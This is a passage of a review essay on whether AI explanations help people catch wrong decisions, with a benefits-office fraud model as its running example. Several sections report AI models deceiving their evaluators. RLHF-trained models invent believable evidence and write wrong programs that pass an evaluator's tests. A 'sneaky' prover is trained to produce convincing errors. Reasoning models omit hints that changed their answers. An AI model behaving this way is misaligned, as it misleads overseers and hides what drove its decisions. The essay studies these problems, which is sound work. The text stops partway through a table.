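Preference training made the model more accurate, but it also made raters more likely to accept the model's answers, right or wrong, as a persuasive text would. Raters' accuracy therefore fell in both wrong-answer cells and rose in both right-answer cells. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the answers more fluent and so removed cues that had helped raters spot the wrong ones.

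They draw attention to the fall in the FP cell from 0.717 to 0.602, but the TN cell is more convincing evidence. They ran eight comparisons, one for each pairing of two model families with four sets of questions. After preference training, the TN cell fell in all eight, by 2 to 6 points, and the FP cell fell in six. The FN cell rose in all eight. The gains on right answers were large enough to raise the overall score in six of the eight, so anyone who uses this measure should look at the cells as well as the average.

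There are two reasons for caution. First, the FP cell seems unstable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the finished Tulu model scores 0.506 and 0.424 in this cell on the same kind of problem, and those gaps are bigger than the fall after preference training. Second, the wrong answers change as a model improves. When a model gets 82% right, its remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, and those errors may be difficult to spot however the model writes. Sorting answers by the earlier verdict corrects for some of this but probably not all.

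The same problem affects the comparison of seven models from 2024 and 2025, in which the more accurate models tended to score lower. On the grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 answered 78% correctly and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% correctly and scored 0.569. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 90% of a harder set of mathematics problems correctly and had the highest score of the seven models on that set, 0.833.

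### New wording or new evidence?

Writing explanations more clearly may not help reviewers catch errors. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in simpler language, without changing the answer or the content. On the grade-school problems, all three styles lowered the score for all three models tested, by up to 0.080. On other questions, the effects were mostly small and included both increases and decreases.

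Making explanations sound uncertain did little better. Rewriting only those that a model was least confident about usually gained less than 0.02, and hedging every explanation worked about as well. A model's confidence is a poor guide to which explanations to hedge, because it often doesn't reflect whether the model is wrong.

Scores improved when the rewrite included information from outside the original explanation. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several other answers to the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the score in all six tests, by 0.024 to 0.083. The method didn't work reliably on factual questions, so for those a stronger model checked each claim separately, and the rewrite included a visible note beside any claim that the model marked as wrong or couldn't verify. This raised the score in all six factual tests, by 0.026 to 0.086.

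Unsurprisingly, readers find more errors when somebody marks them. The results suggest that the supervisor would gain little from a better-written version of the summary without dates. He would gain more from a line saying that the landlord's return ended two months before the tenancy began, or that a colleague had telephoned the landlord.

Nearly all of these scores come from language models acting as raters. The human check used 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems. Each of 19 undergraduates judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one. They gave 127 correct verdicts out of 152 (0.836) without explanations and 123 out of 152 (0.809) with them. The explanations clearly didn't help much, but a difference of four verdicts is too small to show that they hurt.

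The students and the model raters agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 when both had the explanations (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhu and colleagues call this high agreement, which seems generous. They ran no human check on the factual questions.

### Training for approval

Older experiments examined more directly how training might produce convincing errors. They used models that are now several generations out of date, so the results are evidence about a mechanism but provide little evidence about current systems.

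Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people rating a model's answers. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the original model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. This process rewards answers for looking right to raters. Being right is usually the easiest way to look right, but a rater in a hurry will also approve some convincing wrong answers.

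*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote short programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF training.

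| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, although the models had barely become more accurate. The figures for wrong answers accepted cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training.

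The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming results are perhaps more troubling. Evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of these programs passed only 27% of the official tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58% but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

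In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed much of this. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit, and that these bugs may explain a large part of the results. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

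Their criticism is about the training, so the human verdicts on those particular answers presumably still hold. They show that a model's errors can become much more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, but they no longer show that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues still consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The pattern in the newer preference-training results also suggests this, with the weaknesses already described.

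### Training for a weaker checker

If rewarding approval can make errors convincing, a developer might instead reward explanations that don't easily fool a checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They count a model's solutions as legible to people if people accept the correct ones and can't be fooled by similar-looking incorrect ones.

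Their formal version has two conditions. *Completeness* (unrelated to the completeness of a log) requires the model to give correct solutions that the checker accepts. *Soundness* requires the checker to reject every incorrect solution that any model of the same kind could produce, including a deceptive one. No real checker is perfect, so in practice they looked for a high acceptance rate for correct solutions and a low one for incorrect solutions, the same two rates used to calculate d′.

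The training used a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, built with roughly a thousandth of the computing power in the main experiment. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from incorrect ones, using an answer key.
2. The prover solved new problems in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.

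The sneaky solutions then went into the verifier's training for the next round, so tricks that had worked before tended to stop working.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early round the sneaky prover claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and then multiplied correctly, which gave the father's age as 75 when it should be 45. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. (The caseworker made the same kind of mistake with rule 12.)

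The prover's reward has to include correctness. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. In the early rounds, it learned to do this so well that fewer than one in five of its solutions were correct.

A prover trained only to give correct answers, with no verifier, became very accurate. But it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from before the training.

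People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately over the rounds. By the end, they were about as accurate as before any training, although the model now solved many more problems. This result is based on 15,983 judgements by about 70 people. The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge with each round is much weaker, because it comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

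Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, perhaps because it couldn't follow the solutions. When the verifier was as big as the prover, the solutions became accurate but hard for people to read. This suggests that an explanation written for an expert can be illegible to everyone else, although Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the hard-to-read solutions.

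When trained for legibility, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to get the right answer, and a separate "translator" then learns to rewrite its solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The rewritten solution may help a reader test the answer without describing how the first model found it.

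Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of problems, and their method needs an answer key. The closest thing a benefits office has is its file of appeals, which leaves out people who never appealed after the office wrongly stopped their payments.

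## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Developers often attach explanations to AI advice, hoping people will notice when the advice is wrong. In the best-known older test (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020), explanations mostly made people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which requires careful reasoning but no legal knowledge.

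Earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but their AI systems were much more accurate than the participants. In one, people classified hotel reviews as fake or genuine with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. When the AI is that much more accurate, people can raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often. For their own study, Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It scored 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions. For the reviews, they also offered a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI.

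On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. They scored 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped slightly when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to discount its recommendations.

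The software in that study could only highlight words, and experts had to write the explanations for the law questions. Language models now write fluent arguments for almost any answer, and three experiments from 2026 had conflicting results on whether these arguments help.

### Science questions beyond the reader's reach

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tests how an explanation affects people who can't check the answer any other way. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged a language model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They could follow an argument about the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. They were divided into five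 groups of 25, which differed in what they saw beside the answer. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it generates before it answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
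| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People who saw the reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. Their d′, a measure of this ability, was 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with two-sided arguments, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong ones no more often. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

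"False trust" is the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which Palod and colleagues attribute in a footnote to the readers' limited knowledge. Still, every kind of explanation they tried lowered false trust, the problem they warn about in the paper's title.

The groups are also small. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 verdicts, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is roughly seven verdicts, which could easily be chance. The main text gives no significance tests. Reviewers did worst on wrong answers with the one-sided argument and best with the two-sided version, but this is little more than a hint worth following up.

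Participants said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, whether it seems coherent to people, from its *utility*, whether it helps them do what they set out to do. An office that surveyed its supervisors about helpfulness would be measuring plausibility, and might well choose the one-sided argument.

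### Law questions and visual puzzles

Explanations written by a model helped people catch errors on LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) split 80 science and engineering students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten questions, with advice from GPT-5 that was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Correct answers |
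|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Corrected" here means the student rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one. Seeing the AI's explanations led students to correct more of its mistakes and to agree more often with its right advice. The students who saw them were also the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

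The explanations raised students' corrections from 22 to 38, out of 80 answers in each group, which is a sizeable gain. However, Cohen and colleagues report the same test result, to the last digit, for corrections and for overall accuracy. This looks like a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the gain in corrections is statistically significant.

The same researchers asked 100 students to choose the missing panel in grids of shapes. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and students who saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heat map or a set of probabilities made no significant difference. Students given written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the wrong advice, the lowest rate, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. So readers given language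 models' explanations corrected the most wrong advice in one task and the least in another, although the readers in both tasks were similar.

### Source passages against an AI's explanation

A reviewer can also look at the evidence itself. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had asked a model to write plausible false ones. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked closest to the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

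Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted the facts and how often their verdicts were correct. The share of wrong facts accepted, *w*, follows from those two figures. If *r* is the share of right facts accepted, then acceptance is 0.7*r* + 0.3*w* and accuracy is 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*). Subtracting and rearranging gives:

*w* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%.

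| Shown | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted | Correct verdicts | Seconds per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so an office that looked only at overall accuracy would probably choose the explanation, which was the quickest. It would then let through three times as many errors as it would with the passages.

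The comparison is a little unfair to explanations. The researchers prompted the model to justify every fact, including the false ones, but told participants that a second AI would check each fact and explain whether it was right, so participants had good reason to believe it. For some false facts, the model explained why they were wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. The experiment therefore tests explanations that were meant to defend each fact but were presented as checks. A benefits office could easily create the same problem by asking software to "explain the suspension" and giving the result to a supervisor as a review.

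People who saw passages rejected 16% of the correct facts, compared with 9% for people who had the whole article. When answers drew on several parts of an article, people were less accurate with either short form than with the full text, though the difference was not significant for passages.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing

A proposal that predates all three experiments could account for such different results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that verifying it must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

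Fok and Weld's main example is a program that outputs whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program draws a path, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, there may still be another way through. Suppose instead that the maze has three exits and the program identifies the nearest. A path to that exit shows that someone can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this path wouldn't help the person check the answer, but that the shortest paths to all three exits would.

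Suppose a task takes time *R* to redo, an answer takes time *C* to check, and the answer has probability *p* of being right. Checking first and redoing only the wrong answers takes *C* + (1 − *p*)*R* on average, which is less than the time to redo every task if *C* is less than *pR*. For example, if a supervisor needs 40 minutes to work through a suspension from the beginning, and 80% of suspensions are right, a check saves time only if it takes less than 32 minutes. This assumes that the check is always accurate.

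An AI that is usually wrong can still help people who can reliably check its answers. In another of their examples, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. Using the AI's answer only in those cases raises the person's accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the other three they did better, but they did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence, with no explanation. In the five cases where the explanation did let people verify the answer, people working with the AI outperformed both the person and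 the AI alone. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the outcomes had been published. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so they had some freedom in how they sorted the results.

Most of the 2026 results fit this pattern. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and the prompt asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option. The students saw the output unedited, so they could compare the options. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers of one-sided arguments saw a case for only one answer, in subjects where they couldn't judge that case. People checking science articles could consult the source if they were given passages, but had only the model's claims if they were given an explanation. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating a verbal explanation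 back into shapes is itself hard work.

Other results fit less well. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, but they found no gain from experts' explanations of the two most likely options. Explaining two of the four options may have been too little, since the right answer might be one of the others. Their comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, which is a harder baseline to beat than the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues' students had unusual room to improve, because they scored only 48.5% when shown the answer alone and would have scored 60% by copying the AI every time.

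The reader's knowledge mattered as well. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly without an explanation. People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly with no explanation, 51% with a one-sided argument, and between 57% and 59% with a trace, a summary or arguments on both sides. Some of these subgroups are very small. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks differed in the model, the style of explanation and the subject all at once, so nobody can say which of these made the difference.

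The theory implies that a supervisor at the benefits office can't verify a fraud score when he reads it, because the answer depends on facts that nobody has found out yet. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether someone will reoffend. Breaking the score into contributions from each input, the most common kind of explanation in the experiments they collected, doesn't make it verifiable. But the supervisor can verify whether two documents give different rents for the same period. He would probably catch more mistakes if the office asked him to confirm that condition of rule 12 than if it asked whether he agreed with a score of 0.82.

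### Quoting, arguing both sides, judging first

An obvious way to make checking quick is to put the evidence next to the claim. The supervisor's screen could quote "for the year to 31 March" from the landlord's return and "from 1 June" from the tenancy agreement, with the words of rule 12 beneath them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) come to a similar view in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which reviews experiments on false answers from AI. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations on their own can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, so a note that the model often confuses tenancy dates should be more useful than a standard disclaimer.

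Accurate quotations can still mislead if they are chosen to support a particular decision. The passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment came from a search program that was not designed to do this. But a caseworker, or a model asked to support the suspension, could quote both rents accurately and leave out both dates. A link to the full documents gives some protection, at least for supervisors who open it.

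Arguments on both sides would make the dates harder to leave out, because whoever argues against the suspension has a reason to mention them. The evidence is still thin. Palod and colleagues found a small difference. In a pilot by Bansal and colleagues, people were somewhat less inclined to follow wrong advice when they saw explanations for the two most likely answers instead of only one. In the main study, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two approaches. When the second explanation was given only if the AI was unsure, people agreed less with the unsure advice but didn't get significantly more answers right, possibly because doubting one answer to an LSAT question doesn't reveal which of the others is correct. A supervisor has an easier choice, since he can refuse the suspension or send it back.

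A language model can also write a case against a sound decision. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who said they knew the solution, those who saw arguments on both sides judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with the 80% for people who saw no argument. The numbers are again small, but an office that adopted this procedure should count how many sound suspensions its reviewers overturn.

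A different approach is to have reviewers decide before they see any advice. People who read a recommendation and its explanation first may fix on that answer and judge everything else in relation to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In another part of Cohen and colleagues' work, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answers each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but seeing the explanation left it about the same, at 48.8%. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer and then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

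Students who disagreed with the AI were also less likely to adopt its answer if they had been confident in their own. They switched in 82% of cases at the lowest level of confidence and 36% at the highest. This protects a confident reviewer from bad advice and from good advice equally. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an experiment where it seems to have gone too far. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw the verdict of a system with 86% accuracy and could reconsider. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, and scored 53.9% with the system's help against 55.5% without it. (The figures are slightly odd, because switching to so accurate an adviser even 28% of the time should have helped, unless it did much worse on the reviews they saw.)

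Neither experiment had a comparison with people who saw the advice first, so neither shows whether judging first catches more errors. Some software already requires reviewers to judge first. *DOCUEVAL*, a document-assessment tool described by Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), shows the AI's evaluation only after reviewers finish their own. It then displays the two side by side, with quoted evidence and the relevant policy clause for each criterion. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the tool on one research paper and do not measure whether reviewers find more mistakes with it.

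But a reviewer who judges everything first saves no time. The office could apply the idea to a single question by having the supervisor type in which months each document covers before he sees the score or the recommendation. That takes about a minute, and it would have exposed the mistake in the woman's case.

All of these experiments were short, and between 16% and 50% of the advice in them was wrong. A supervisor reviewing suspensions at the end of a long afternoon, when only one in fifty is wrong, will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than the participants did.

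### Is an accurate model enough?

Buijsman sets out the case of some philosophers who think this whole effort is misplaced. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor may trust a reliable system's recommended dose of chemotherapy without knowing why it chose that dose. London points out that medicine has long used treatments that nobody could fully explain, and that hospitals harm patients if they prefer a less accurate system because it is easier to understand. Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without looking inside the model. If an opaque fraud model were right 95% of the time and an explainable one 88%, choosing the explainable model would mean seven more wrong decisions in every hundred.

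The experiments give this argument some support, since explanations that so often fail to help may not be worth a loss of accuracy. Among the students answering LSAT questions, every group except the one with the AI's explanations did worse than the AI alone. Fok and Weld also accept that someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and that deferring is sensible even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong.

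For the sake of argument, Buijsman accepts the objectors' view that only outcomes matter. But he points out that in high-stakes settings a person and a system usually produce the outcome together, so the system's accuracy alone is a poor guide. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Those given an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those given a 75% accurate one. Blanchard and colleagues cite a medical example in which members of the public who consulted language models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary sources. Buijsman also argues that an organisation needs to know why a decision went wrong before it can make the right change.

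The reply shows that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions, but not that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that the explanations available today typically fall short. A defender of accuracy could also conclude from the case of the recruiters that they should be removed from the decision.

That would only be safe if the office knew how accurate its model was, and good test results don't guarantee that if investigators found most of the known frauds in one district. Durán and Jongsma's idea of reliability goes beyond test scores to cover how people specified, coded, used and maintained the system, and whether experts have reason to think its inputs are relevant to the question. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard, however well it scored. An outsider can only confirm this kind of reliability from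 records of the process, so even someone who needs no explanation of the output needs most of the other records.

Buijsman proposes asking whether people can explain the final decision, rather than whether the model can be explained. He would avoid arrangements in which software effectively decides and a person checks the result. An opaque model could still choose which claims a caseworker opens. If the caseworker then found two different rents for the same month, he could justify the suspension from the documents and rule 12, without mentioning the score. But he couldn't tell the woman why the office had opened her file and not her neighbour's unless somebody could explain the score of 0.82.

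## Does the explanation describe how the decision was made?

A reviewer can check an explanation, find it true, and still not know what the software did. Suppose the fraud model scores another tenant's claim 0.82, and the software attaches a reason: "The landlord's return and the tenancy agreement give different rents for June." The rents do differ, and rule 12 permits a suspension on those facts. But the model never used the rents. It gave the claim a high score because the tenant lives in the eastern district, where investigators had found most of the known frauds.

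The explanation is then correct about the merits but not *faithful*, because it doesn't describe the factors that produced the output. An overseer who believed it would wrongly expect the model to ignore an eastern tenant whose documents agree and to flag a western tenant whose documents don't. An unfaithful explanation may help someone judge the current case, but it doesn't help them predict what the system will do in other cases.

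People give unfaithful explanations too. A caseworker may write that he stopped a payment because of the rents when he stopped it because the queue was long. An auditor could test for this by giving caseworkers pairs of files that differ in one detail, but the caseworkers might recognise the second file. Software is easier to test, because anyone with access can run it on an altered file as often as they like.

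### Splitting a score into factors

The bank's sum for its loan applicant came from SHAP, a *feature attribution* technique, which divides one score among the inputs. An invented model shows what such a sum can and can't reveal. The model gives a score of 0.82 to any claim that comes from the east or has two different rents on file, and 0.22 to every other claim. Half of all claims come from the east, one in five has different rents, and the two facts are unrelated. So 60% of claims score 0.82, and the average score is 0.58.

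SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how far the expected score moves at each step, and averages the results over every possible order. Take an eastern tenant with different rents. If the address comes first, the expected score rises from 0.58 to 0.82, and the rents then add nothing. If the rents come first, they get the whole 0.24 and the address gets nothing. On average, each gets half:

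0.58 (average) + 0.12 (address) + 0.12 (rents) = 0.82

The sum is correct. But suppose the tenant proves that her rent simply went up, and the office corrects the file. Someone reading the sum would probably subtract 0.12 and expect a new score of 0.70, below the threshold of 0.75. The model would still give her 0.82, because her address is enough by itself to produce that score.

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the factor that the explanation cites and run the model again. Here that would expose the wrong prediction, but a tester who changed only the rents or only the address might wrongly conclude that neither matters, because the score would stay at 0.82. It falls to 0.22 only when both change. If changing one factor has no effect, that factor may have played no part, or another factor may have been enough without it.

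Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a broader test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. One of the methods they test, the partial dependence plot, gives the average score the model would produce if every claim had the same value for one input. In the invented model, that average is 0.82 if every claim is eastern and 0.34 if every claim is western. It is 0.82 if the rents always differ and 0.52 if they always agree. The overall average is 0.58, so the effects are +0.24 for eastern, −0.24 for western, +0.24 for rents that differ and −0.06 for rents that agree. Adding a claim's two effects to 0.58 gives its rebuilt score.

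| Claim | Share of claims | Model's score | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, rents differ | 10% | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| East, rents agree | 40% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| West, rents differ | 10% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| West, rents agree | 40% | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The rebuilt scores account for 83% of the variation in the real ones and fall on the right side of the threshold for nine claims in ten. The exceptions are claims from western tenants with different rents, which the explanation wrongly clears. The error comes from describing an "or" as a sum of separate effects, and Selbæk and Hammer prove that no other such sum fits the model better when the inputs are independent, as they are here.

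In tests on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones, the best explanation method depended on whether the inputs were related. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots when the inputs were independent, but did best on real data with related inputs. The study also checked whether common quality measures would give worse scores to deliberately damaged explanations. The damaged versions scored better on two of these measures, complexity and sparseness. The study's own test measures how much a fixed formula can extract from an explanation, which may differ from what a person would understand.

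Even an explanation that reproduces a model's predictions well may cite the wrong factors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race, so a second model that uses race could mimic the first quite closely. The second model would produce explanations such as "predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the first never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use. In the housing case, if rents are higher in the east, an attribution could assign to the rent an effect that comes from the address.

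Attributions for images, called *saliency maps*, have a longer record of misleading people. They highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them by destroying what the model had learned. One test replaced the model's internal settings with random numbers. The other trained it on shuffled labels, so that it memorised the training pictures but could only guess at new ones. A faithful map should change a great deal in both tests. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the settings were random, and they looked much like the output of a program that just traces edges. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the first test's results depend on the pictures. Guided Backpropagation passed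 on tasks designed to avoid this problem, so a pass or failure is evidence about a method on one kind of data.

### "Had your score been below 0.75"

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. The office could tell the woman that if her score had been below 0.75, the model wouldn't have flagged her claim. This explanation is faithful, and it includes the threshold, which the SHAP sum leaves out. But it doesn't show why her score was 0.82, so she can't use it to find a mistake.

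A more useful counterfactual changes a fact about the claim. Under the invented model, a western tenant could learn that her score would have been 0.22 if her two documents had agreed. Anyone with the model can confirm this by running it once. An eastern tenant whose documents agree would learn that she would have scored 0.22 if she had lived in the west. An auditor looking for unfair treatment would want to know this.

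Each of these statements covers one altered claim and can be accurate without describing the general rule. The western tenant might reasonably conclude that matching documents keep people safe, but an eastern neighbour with matching documents would still score 0.82.

A decision also usually has more than one counterfactual. In Rudin's example, an applicant could have got a loan by owing $5,000 less and saving 50% more, or by finding a job that paid $500 more a week. The lender would ideally report the easiest change for the applicant, but it doesn't know which one that is, and the applicant may not know until they try. As with recourse, advice about what to change is little help to a woman who has done nothing wrong.

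### Planting a hint

Language models can describe their reasoning in ordinary sentences, usually before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, looks much more like an account of a decision than a column of numbers does. Palod and colleagues note that people often read it as a record of how the model reached its answer, despite evidence that it may not be one. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning, and summarizing can also leave things out.

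Suppose the office has a language model read each file and recommend a decision. One file has a note from an earlier reviewer at the top: "Looks like fraud to me." The model recommends a suspension and gives three sensible sentences about the rents as its reasoning, without mentioning the note. An auditor can test whether the note mattered by running the file again without it. If the recommendation changes, the original reasoning left out something that affected the result.

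In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign of openness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

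Young tested DeepSeek-R1 again, along with 11 other models whose weights are publicly available, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, which was always wrong. The five hints that added text to the question were influential 10,276 times.

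Two automatic scorers then looked for acknowledgements. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
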